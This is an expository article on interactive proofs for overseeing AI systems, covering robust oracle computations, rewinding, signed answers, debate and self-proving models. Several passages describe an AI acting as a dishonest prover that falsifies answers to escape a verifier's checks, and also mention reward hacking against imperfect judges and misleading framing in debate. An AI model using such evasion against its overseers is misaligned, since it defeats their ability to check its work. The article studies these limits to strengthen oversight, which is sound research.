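*How to Avoid Debate*, by Chen and colleagues, reports a claim by the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. The team treats this as a rule of thumb. Its first aim, according to UK AISI's *Debate Sequence*, is to train honest AI systems through scalable oversight, which means supervising AI on tasks that people can't fully check. Such schemes depend on human judgement, which nobody can rewrite as a polynomial. But the protocols from earlier sections still apply when an AI system makes a claim about an ordinary program.

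### When one answer decides the result

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no single-prover protocol can soundly check every computation that uses an oracle if the verifier makes far fewer oracle queries than the computation does (summarised in *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation*). This holds even for arguments, where a cheating prover has limited computing power.

For example, suppose a program takes an input of a million symbols, asks an oracle 10^12 yes-or-no questions and outputs whether the number of yeses is even or odd. The oracle's answers are independent coin tosses. A verifier working alone has to ask every question, because if it skips even one, the number of yeses is equally likely to be even or odd.

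A prover can't help the verifier much. A dishonest prover can pick one question at random, pretend the answer is the opposite, and otherwise act as the honest prover would. Unless the verifier asks that question, it sees an honest proof about a slightly different oracle and accepts. If it asks 10^7 questions, it has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding the altered answer. To reject the lie with probability 1/2, it would have to ask roughly half of all the questions. The dishonest prover does hardly more work than the honest one, so cryptography doesn't help either.

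*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) describes the computation behind the original proof. The claim is that some row in a huge table of random bits contains only zeros. The paper compares a row to a molecule and its bits to laboratory tests the molecule must pass. Even if the prover names the row, a single failed test would rule it out, so the verifier has to repeat every test.

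Some computations with oracles therefore have no doubly efficient proof, whatever the answer is for P. If P equaled L, every problem in P would have a doubly efficient proof, but the program that counts yeses would still have none. That program needs only about 40 bits of memory for its counter and has very small depth, so the impossibility doesn't come from large memory or depth. The result also isn't evidence that the answer for P is no, because a lying prover can't misrepresent a program whose text the verifier can read.

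### Computations that survive some wrong answers

Chen and colleagues avoid the impossibility result by restricting which computations they check. They call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong.

Suppose a program sends reviewers 100,000 questions about passages in a company's records and reports whether most answers are yes. If 56% are yes, changing 5% of the answers can't change the result. A transcript of questions and answers that leads to the opposite result must therefore contain more than 5% wrong answers, and a small random sample will probably include a wrong answer.

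But the verifier doesn't have a record to sample from. If it asks the prover for entries, a dishonest prover can invent them as it goes along. It can also give true answers to questions that the program never asked. The protocol for questions that depend only on the input prevents both:

1. The parties run an interactive proof of proximity on the record, for the claim that these answers lead the program to the stated result. At the end, the verifier has a short list of entries it needs to read.
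2. The prover sends these entries, and the verifier asks the oracle the same questions to check the answers.
3. The parties use the layer-by-layer protocol to check that the program really asks these questions on this input.

If the checks in steps 2 and 3 succeed, the entries almost certainly come from the true record. If the stated result is false, the true record is far from every record that would lead to that result, because the computation is robust. The proof of proximity therefore almost certainly rejects.

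### Questions that depend on earlier answers

Step 3 fails if the program makes follow-up queries. For example, it might query the oracle about each passage and then use the answers to choose further queries. The layer-by-layer protocol can't check these further queries because they depend on the oracle.

Chen and colleagues divide the questions into levels, where each question depends only on answers from earlier levels. With two levels, the parties run a second proof of proximity on the first level's record to check that its answers lead to the follow-up questions the prover sent.

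However, a proof of proximity shows only that some record close to the true one leads to those questions. Changing one answer may be enough to change a follow-up question, even though the program's final result is robust. Many nearby records could therefore lead to different follow-up questions, and a liar could choose among them after learning which entries the verifier wants to read.

The prover therefore has to send a checksum of each level's record at the start. As in the batch protocols for small-memory computations, at most one record near the true one fits the checksum, so a lying prover can't switch between records later. The parties work backwards from the last of the d levels to the first. The first level's questions depend only on the input, so the layer-by-layer protocol can check them. A lying prover may still give a few wrong answers undetected in each level, but the protocol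 limits them to a fraction ε in total, too few to change the result.

Collision-resistant hashing makes this much simpler. The prover puts the complete record into a hash tree and sends the root. It then uses Kilian's argument to show that the record under the root leads to the stated result. Kilian's argument works here because the record already contains the answers, so the claim no longer involves the oracle. The verifier then has the prover reveal 2/ε random entries and checks each one with the oracle. The root fixes all levels at once, so there is no need to go through them one by one.

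### Oracles that are polynomials

Chen and colleagues also give an argument for computations that aren't robust, provided that the oracle is a low-degree polynomial O and answers questions at every point of a large field. The prover commits to two polynomials, G and F, where G(i) is the program's i-th question and F(i) is the answer. If the prover is honest, F(z) = O(G(z)) at every point z. The verifier picks a random point u, obtains G(u) and F(u), and uses one oracle query to check that F(u) = O(G(u)). The prover uses Kilian's argument to show that the program reaches the stated result with these questions and answers.

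For example, take the numbers modulo 101 and let O(z) = z². Suppose the program queries O at 3 and 5, so G(z) = 2z + 1. The true answers are 9 and 25, and F(z) = O(G(z)) = 4z² + 4z + 1. A liar could change the second answer to 26 by using 4z² + 5z instead, which agrees with F only at z = 1. At u = 10, the liar's polynomial gives 46, but O(G(10)) = O(21) = 37. One wrong answer changes F almost everywhere, so this method would also work for counting yeses if the oracle were such a polynomial.

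Any database has a low-degree extension, but evaluating it at a random point generally means adding up terms for all the database's entries. The verifier would need a trusted source to do this evaluation, and a person can't answer such questions at all. Chen and colleagues see their protocol as a first step towards handling oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn, but they leave handling such oracles as an open problem.

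### How much the verifier has to ask

The table compares the four protocols. Q is the number of queries the computation makes, and D is its depth. The first two protocols accept a false claim with probability at most 2^-σ. The bounds omit constants, logarithmic factors, query length and the security parameter.

| Condition | Sound against | Verifier's time | Questions the verifier asks |
|---|---|---|---|
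| Robust, one level | every liar | σ · (εQD + 1/ε + n) | σ/ε |
| Robust, d levels | every liar | σd · (εQD + 1/ε + n) | σd/ε |
| Robust, any number of levels | limited computing power | 1/ε + n | 1/ε |
| Low-degree oracle | limited computing power | n | 1 |

Suppose each answer in the example with 100,000 questions takes a reviewer one minute. Asking all of them would take about 1,670 hours, most of a working year. With ε = 5%, the protocol based on hashing needs 2/ε = 40 questions, which take 40 minutes. If more than 5% of the answers in the record are wrong, the chance that all 40 checks miss the errors is at most 0.95^40, or about 13%. With 270 questions, which take four and a half hours, that chance falls below one in a million. The protocol would need the same number of checks for these error bounds if the program asked a million questions.

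The calculation assumes that the honest prover has all 100,000 answers, which is possible in the model because it can query the oracle without limit. In practice, an AI system would have to predict the reviewers' answers, or the reviewers would have to answer every question themselves. If 97% of its predictions were right, the 40 answers the verifier checks would all be right with a probability of only about 30%, so the verifier would usually reject a true result. A more tolerant verifier would have to distinguish an error rate of 3% from one of 5%, which takes more than a thousand questions.

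Without cryptography, the term εQD can dominate the verifier's running time. For 100,000 questions and a depth of 100, it is 500,000. But for 10^12 database queries at the same depth and robustness, it is 5 · 10^12, far from near-linear for an input of a million symbols. The verifier can reduce this by using a smaller ε, since a computation that tolerates 5% wrong answers also tolerates fewer. With ε = 10^-7, the terms εQD and 1/ε are both 10^7. In general, choosing ε to balance these terms reduces them to about √(QD), so the verifier is near-linear only if QD is at most about n². The depth of the computation also remains an obstacle, as it was without an oracle.

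### Rewinding the prover

Guan and colleagues remove the term εQD by letting the verifier restore the prover to an earlier state, as one can with a saved copy of an AI model. Once the prover has computed its long record, the verifier rewinds the prover to that point before asking each question about the record. Like the separate copies in cross-examination, the rewound prover can't adapt its answers to the other questions. After reading the circuit once in advance, the verifier needs about n + 1/ε steps and 1/ε oracle queries, plus the time to read the output. The protocol is sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power, unless the prover can store information somewhere that the verifier doesn't rewind.

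Chen and colleagues had asked for experiments, and Guan and colleagues ran one with images of handwritten digits. Their oracle was a small classifier that takes six pixels of an image and outputs whether they suggest a given digit. The computation queried the oracle on up to 67 million random selections of pixels and took the majority answer. The verifier needed a median of about 76 queries for an error of 2^-40, or about one in a trillion. For the largest computation, the verifier took 12% as long as running the computation directly, and the prover took about 60 times as long.

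By the same formula as before, 76 checks give such a small error only if ε is about 0.3, which corresponds to a majority of about 80%. The experiment therefore shows that the protocol can run at this scale on a large vote with a clear winner, but it doesn't show how many practical tasks are robust.

### Does asking several people make a computation robust?

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural assumption for human judgement. People make mistakes, so a result that depends on every answer being right isn't worth much. Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority. They list turning this idea into a theoretical model as another open problem.

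Asking several people the same question can make a computation less robust. Suppose a contract is acceptable only if all 1,000 of its clauses are. If the program asks one lawyer about each clause, a liar can change the result by falsifying one answer in 1,000, or 0.1%. If it instead asks 15 lawyers about each clause and takes the majority, a liar has to falsify at most eight answers about a single clause. That is eight out of 15,000, or about 0.05%. The rule of 2/ε would then require about 3,750 checks, while asking one lawyer about every clause takes only 1,000.

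The majority votes protect against the lawyers' own mistakes if those mistakes are independent. If each lawyer is wrong about 10% of clauses, independently of the others, a majority of 15 is wrong on only about one clause in 30,000. But the lawyers' errors may be correlated, for instance if they all learned the same outdated rule. If they are all wrong about the same 10% of clauses, the majority is wrong about 10% too. None of the protocols would detect this, because they treat the oracle's answers as correct by definition. The computation can be very robust even if all the lawyers make the same mistake.

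The assumption fits best when the result summarises many answers and has a clear margin, such as a finding that most passages in a large archive concern one topic. It fails for close votes. With 50.1% yeses, ε is only about 0.1%, and the verifier needs about 2,000 checks. Chen and colleagues' definition requires robustness on every input, which rules out a simple majority vote because some inputs produce near ties. Guan and colleagues require it only for the input the parties are checking.

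### Answers with a signature

Another solution is for the oracle to digitally sign each answer. Anyone can check a signature, but only the holder of a secret key can produce one. The prover then shows that the program reaches the stated result using only signed answers. A dishonest prover with limited computing power can't forge a signature, so the verifier doesn't have to query the oracle, and the method works even if a single answer decides the result.

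*Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* uses signatures to build one-message arguments that anyone can check, assuming that learning with errors is hard. For deterministic programs with short questions and answers, the verifier's time is n times a polynomial in log T and the security parameter. Chiesa and colleagues assume only collision-resistant hashing, but their protocol takes several messages. It also keeps the prover's confidential data secret.

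*Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* also shows that robustness alone isn't enough for such public one-message arguments. Even for a majority vote, they are impossible if the public parameters are short and the verifier follows a fixed procedure that checks only a few answers. Roughly, a prover that can predict which answers the verifier will check can falsify other answers. For robust computations, the verifier therefore has to keep its choice of questions secret until the prover has committed to its answers.

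Signatures work well for a database whose owner can sign every entry it returns. They help less when the oracle is a person, because that person would have to answer and sign all 100,000 questions. The verifier must also trust the signer to sign only genuine answers and keep the key secret.

All of these protocols assume that the verifier knows which program the prover should run and lacks only the time to run it or to ask all of the program's questions. For some tasks that people want to give to AI systems, nobody can write such a program. The last open problem that Chen and colleagues list is whether any protocol could check those tasks.

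## What would a negative answer mean for overseeing AI systems?

Plans for supervising powerful AI systems usually assume that checking a system's work takes much less effort than doing it. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes scalable oversight as requiring the overseer to evaluate a more capable system with substantially fewer resources. If checking took as much effort as the work, people would have to repeat the work or trust the system.

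Researchers disagree about how widely the assumption holds. Much of the debate is about alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, because some developers want AI systems to do more of it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that for "fuzzy" research tasks, which people find hard to supervise, human approval doesn't show that the work is correct. UK AISI gives four reasons why reviewers may miss an AI system's errors:

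- Training removes the mistakes that reviewers catch and leaves the ones they don't.
- AI systems make mistakes that don't look like human mistakes.
- Some of their arguments may be too difficult for people to evaluate.
- Systems with the same weights and training data may make the same errors, so agreement between them means little.

In a 2026 post on its Alignment Science Blog, the AI company Anthropic avoids the problem by automating only alignment tasks that public benchmarks can score, such as reducing deception. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that computing power can multiply the work AI systems produce, while the supply of human checking grows slowly.

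In the recorded talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike claims that academic research, including alignment research, is easier to evaluate than to produce. *Note on something from the superalignment section of Leopold Aschenbrenner’s recent blog* calls a similar claim "largely-unsubstantiated" and points out that a reviewer has to tell excellent work from acceptable work as well as recognise bad papers.

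### What the analogy with NP leaves out

A member of Leike's audience brought up cryptographic signatures, which are much easier to verify than to forge. NP is full of such examples.

But "easy to check" has a weaker meaning in the definition of NP. A polynomial-time verifier may take n^100 steps, and for a problem in P it can ignore the witness and compute the answer itself. The definition therefore doesn't determine whether a near-linear verifier can check a computation of n^3 steps.

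Witnesses are also better suited to claims that something exists. An AI system can prove that a program has a security flaw by demonstrating an attack, but there may be no comparable evidence that a program has no flaws. Claims about the result of a long computation pose the same difficulty.

### What the overseer would face

A negative answer would mean that for some problem in P, no protocol lets an overseer check the answer of a single untrusted prover with statistical soundness in near-linear time, including the time to read every message. An honest AI system could then have the right answer and still be unable to convince an overseer working under these constraints.

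A more capable AI system wouldn't help if it still runs in polynomial time. Even unlimited computing power wouldn't help if the problem needs more than near-linear memory.

Suppose that the program with a table of 10^12 entries solves one of these problems, though nobody knows whether any such program does. An AI system runs it in a data centre for 17 minutes and reports that the output is 1. The same run would take 32 years on the overseer's laptop. The overseer could ask a second data centre to repeat the run, but would then have to trust that data centre. The overseer could also use a protocol based on cryptography or keep the prover from changing its record, but either would rely on a further assumption.

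An overseer could also spend more time checking. A negative answer rules out a near-linear verifier, but not one that takes n^2 steps. For an input of a million symbols, that is 10^12 steps, which the laptop completes in 17 minutes. In this example, a negative answer could have little practical effect. The consequences would be much worse if no fixed exponent were enough for all of P, because the time needed for checking would then have to keep growing with the time needed for the work.

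### What would remain possible

A negative answer would mean only that at least one problem in P has no doubly efficient interactive proof. The prover could still use the methods described earlier to show a perfect matching, an optimal solution to a linear program or the absence of a clique. An overseer that mostly deals with tasks like these might never encounter a problem that lacks such a proof.

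A negative answer would also be a worst-case statement. For a hard problem, every protocol fails on some inputs, but these could be rare or very long. A protocol that works on 99% of the inputs people actually have might be good enough, provided that it rejects false claims on all of those inputs.

UK AISI's four reasons for doubt about automated alignment research concern human reviewers and the way developers train AI systems. They would apply just as much if every problem in P had a doubly efficient proof, so a negative answer would not confirm those doubts either.

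### Which oversight schemes depend on the answer

The table shows how a no would affect the main schemes and which assumption each one relies on most.

| Scheme | Effect of a no | Assumption that carries the weight |
|---|---|---|
| One prover, statistical soundness | No near-linear check for some problem in P | The task has small depth, little memory or another helpful structure |
| One prover, cryptography | None | The liar can't solve certain problems that researchers believe to be hard |
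| Fixed written record, sampled at random | None | Nobody can change the record after learning the questions |
| Debate, read in full | The same limit, if the no comes from a need for memory | One debater is honest and can find the other's error |
| Debate, read in part | None | One debater is honest and can find the other's error, and neither can adapt earlier answers to the judge's questions |
| Human judgement as an oracle, one prover | Adds to a limit that already exists | A few wrong answers can't change the result, or a trusted person signs every answer |

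If every problem in P can be solved with near-linear memory, but some can be solved within that limit only by slow algorithms, then debates that the judge reads in full might still work where a single prover fails.

The entry for cryptography also needs a qualification, because new algorithms can refute hardness assumptions. In October 2026, the AI company OpenAI claimed that one of its models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that satisfiability takes exponential time even when each condition in the formula involves only three variables. According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, Williams and two of the researchers who proposed the hypothesis are in a group that is to check the proof. If the claim is right, the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Williams used in his argument about recursion, is also false.

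Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026), a Turkish news report, also reports that Anthropic published a separate proof of the same claim. When Williams asked whether encryption was affected, OpenAI said it was reasonably confident that nothing had broken. But Guan and colleagues cite another preprint that uses the two claimed results to attack elliptic-curve cryptography faster than previously thought possible. They see this as a reason not to rely on cryptography for AI oversight. None of these claims is itself an attack on the hash functions in Kilian's argument.

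Their alternative is rewinding, which enforces a fixed record if the overseer controls the computer the AI runs on. Guan and colleagues show that rewinding is as powerful as questioning several provers that can't communicate. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) explains that two such provers can prove the result of any T-step computation to a verifier whose running time is near-linear in the input length plus a power of log T. The verifier can catch a lie even if both provers are dishonest, unlike in debate, where one must be honest.

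Rewinding can also require less computation than cryptography. Guan and colleagues took Flock, a fast proof system for evaluating a hash function many times, and replaced its cryptographic commitments with rewinding. On the largest batch, the prover's time fell from 19.8 to 10.6 seconds. Part of the gain comes from a lower security requirement, because a dishonest prover gets only one attempt against a live verifier, while someone forging a one-message argument can keep trying in private. However, the theory does not count the work of restoring the prover's state, and a real AI model would have to copy its state before every question.

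If the result is a plain majority vote of human judgements with a clear margin, the overseer may not need a prover. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier in their experiment with handwritten digits could have estimated the result by sampling about as many answers as it checked. A prover becomes useful when the program processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions.

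### Would a yes be enough?

If the answer is yes, an overseer could in principle check the output of any polynomial-time program that someone has written down. The proof would show that the program gave the stated output on a given input, but not that the program does what people want. For example, a proof could confirm that a tax program ran as written even if the program used last year's rates.

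The same is true of neural networks. According to *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), a proof of inference certifies that an output is what a given trained model computes from a given input. This lets a customer check that a company used the promised model and not a cheaper one. Chiesa and colleagues list zero-knowledge versions of such proofs for networks ranging from image classifiers to large language models. A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing about confidential data, such as the network's weights, beyond the truth of the claim.

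A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and each token takes one forward pass through the network. Forward passes are well suited to the layer-by-layer protocol. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) cites a theorem by Merrill and Sabharwal about transformers, the standard design for language models. If a transformer has a fixed number of layers and calculates with limited precision, a circuit of polynomial size and constant depth can simulate it. (The circuit's gates can have many inputs and count how many of them are 1.)

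But the network's weights are part of the input, so the verifier must read them. Suppose a model has 10^12 weights and performs about two operations per weight for each token. The laptop would take about 33 minutes to generate one token by itself and at least 17 minutes just to read the weights, so a proof for a single token would save very little time. Generating 100,000 tokens would take the laptop more than six years, but checking a proof would still require reading the weights only once. With Guan and colleagues' protocol, the laptop could read the network in advance and reuse this preparation for later proofs.

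Each token a model generates depends on the ones before it, so a circuit that generates 100,000 tokens is about 100,000 times as deep as a circuit that generates one. But the finished text can serve as a certificate. Given the whole text, a verifier can use a shallow circuit to check all the tokens at once, testing whether each is what the model would produce after the preceding text. This works if the model chooses its tokens by a fixed rule or with random numbers supplied by the verifier.

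The shortcut fails if the model writes more intermediate text than the overseer can read, or if it runs other programs and stores their results in large files. The model's computation may then resemble the program with the table of 10^12 entries, and the open question about P matters again.

None of these proofs shows that the model's answer is true. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a student who asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. The student knows that the model scores 90% on algebra tests, but not whether this answer is right. A proof of inference would be equally valid whether the answer was right or wrong.

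### Models that prove their answers

Amit and colleagues propose training the model to prove its own answers correct. They start with a verifier for the task, such as a program that checks solutions to algebra problems. A self-proving model gives an answer and then responds to the verifier's queries about it.

The verifier must be sound on every input and against every model, but the model only has to succeed on typical inputs. The model's verifiability is the probability that it convinces the verifier of its answer on a randomly drawn input. If this probability is 96% and the verifier accepts any wrong answer with probability at most 1%, the model's answers are right at least 95% of the time. The user also learns which answers to rely on, because the verifier almost always rejects wrong ones.

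This also avoids a problem with using one AI system to check another. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* warns that if the two systems share weaknesses, such checking can increase confidence while hiding more errors. A verifier with a mathematical proof of soundness doesn't depend on the AI system's judgement.

Amit and colleagues tested the idea on finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 252 and 198, the answer is 18. A model can prove this by also giving the multipliers 4 and −5. The verifier checks that 18 divides both numbers and that 4 · 252 − 5 · 198 = 18. Any common divisor must therefore divide 18, so none can be larger. A wrong answer always fails one of these checks.

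They propose two ways to train such a model:

- In transcript learning, the model learns to imitate conversations that the verifier accepted.
- In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model holds its own conversations with a simulated verifier and learns from those that end in acceptance. This only works if the model already succeeds some of the time, so transcript learning can come first.

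Paper Notes, a website that summarises research papers, reports that the model reached 96% verifiability after transcript learning with annotations, which add the calculation's intermediate steps to the transcripts. The remaining 4% includes any wrong answers as well as right answers the model failed to prove.

This result shows that a model can learn to produce proofs for a simple task. It is weak evidence about how much computation oversight requires, because a standard algorithm finds the greatest common divisor almost as quickly as the verifier checks it. Amit and colleagues also prove that transcript learning succeeds under simplifying assumptions that may not hold for real networks. In their bound, the number of training examples grows with the square of the length of the prover's messages, so long proofs could be much harder to learn.

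Doubly efficient proofs are useful for oversight because a polynomial-time honest prover can generate the training conversations. If some computations in P have no doubly efficient proof, no polynomial-time honest prover will work on every input for those tasks. Training might still produce a model that succeeds on most inputs, which is all verifiability requires. Developers can also generate a proof first and then construct a question it answers, as long as the resulting questions resemble the ones people will ask.

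In a newer version of their paper, Amit and colleagues report that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now a widely used training method, is a form of their second method. In practice, though, the reward often comes from comparing the model's answer with a known solution, which gives the user no proof when the question is new. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) uses a person who may make mistakes, rather than a program, to check the answer. Zhang and Sedoc's 2025 version of this approach assumed an idealised verifier.

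### Tasks that nobody can specify

A self-proving model needs a verifier that already defines what counts as correct. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) sets three requirements for a useful verifier: its decisions must track the truth, checking must take far less effort than producing the work, and a model trained against it must not be able to earn rewards systematically for false claims. The paper argues that such verifiers exist only in formal domains, such as mathematical proofs, running programs and games with fixed rules.

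The paper also simulates an imperfect judge whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality. When this judge picks the best of 4,096 candidates, true quality improves about half as much as it would with a perfect judge, so an imperfect judge is still useful in this simple model. The paper cites more serious evidence from earlier experiments by Gao and colleagues. As they optimised a model against a fixed learned judge, the judge's scores kept rising, but true quality peaked and then fell.

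Experts often check research that produces arguments and concepts mainly by thinking about it. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith distinguishes judging the work from judging the process that produced it, which can include examining how developers built and trained the AI system. He expects conceptual research to be harder to evaluate than experimental research, and suggests automating experimental research first and using it to test better ways of evaluating conceptual research.

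*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* points out that a debater can tell the truth and still choose how to frame the evidence. A human judge may then reach the right verdict on the question at hand but carry a misleading impression into later decisions. Soundness doesn't prevent this, because it only limits which claims the verifier accepts.
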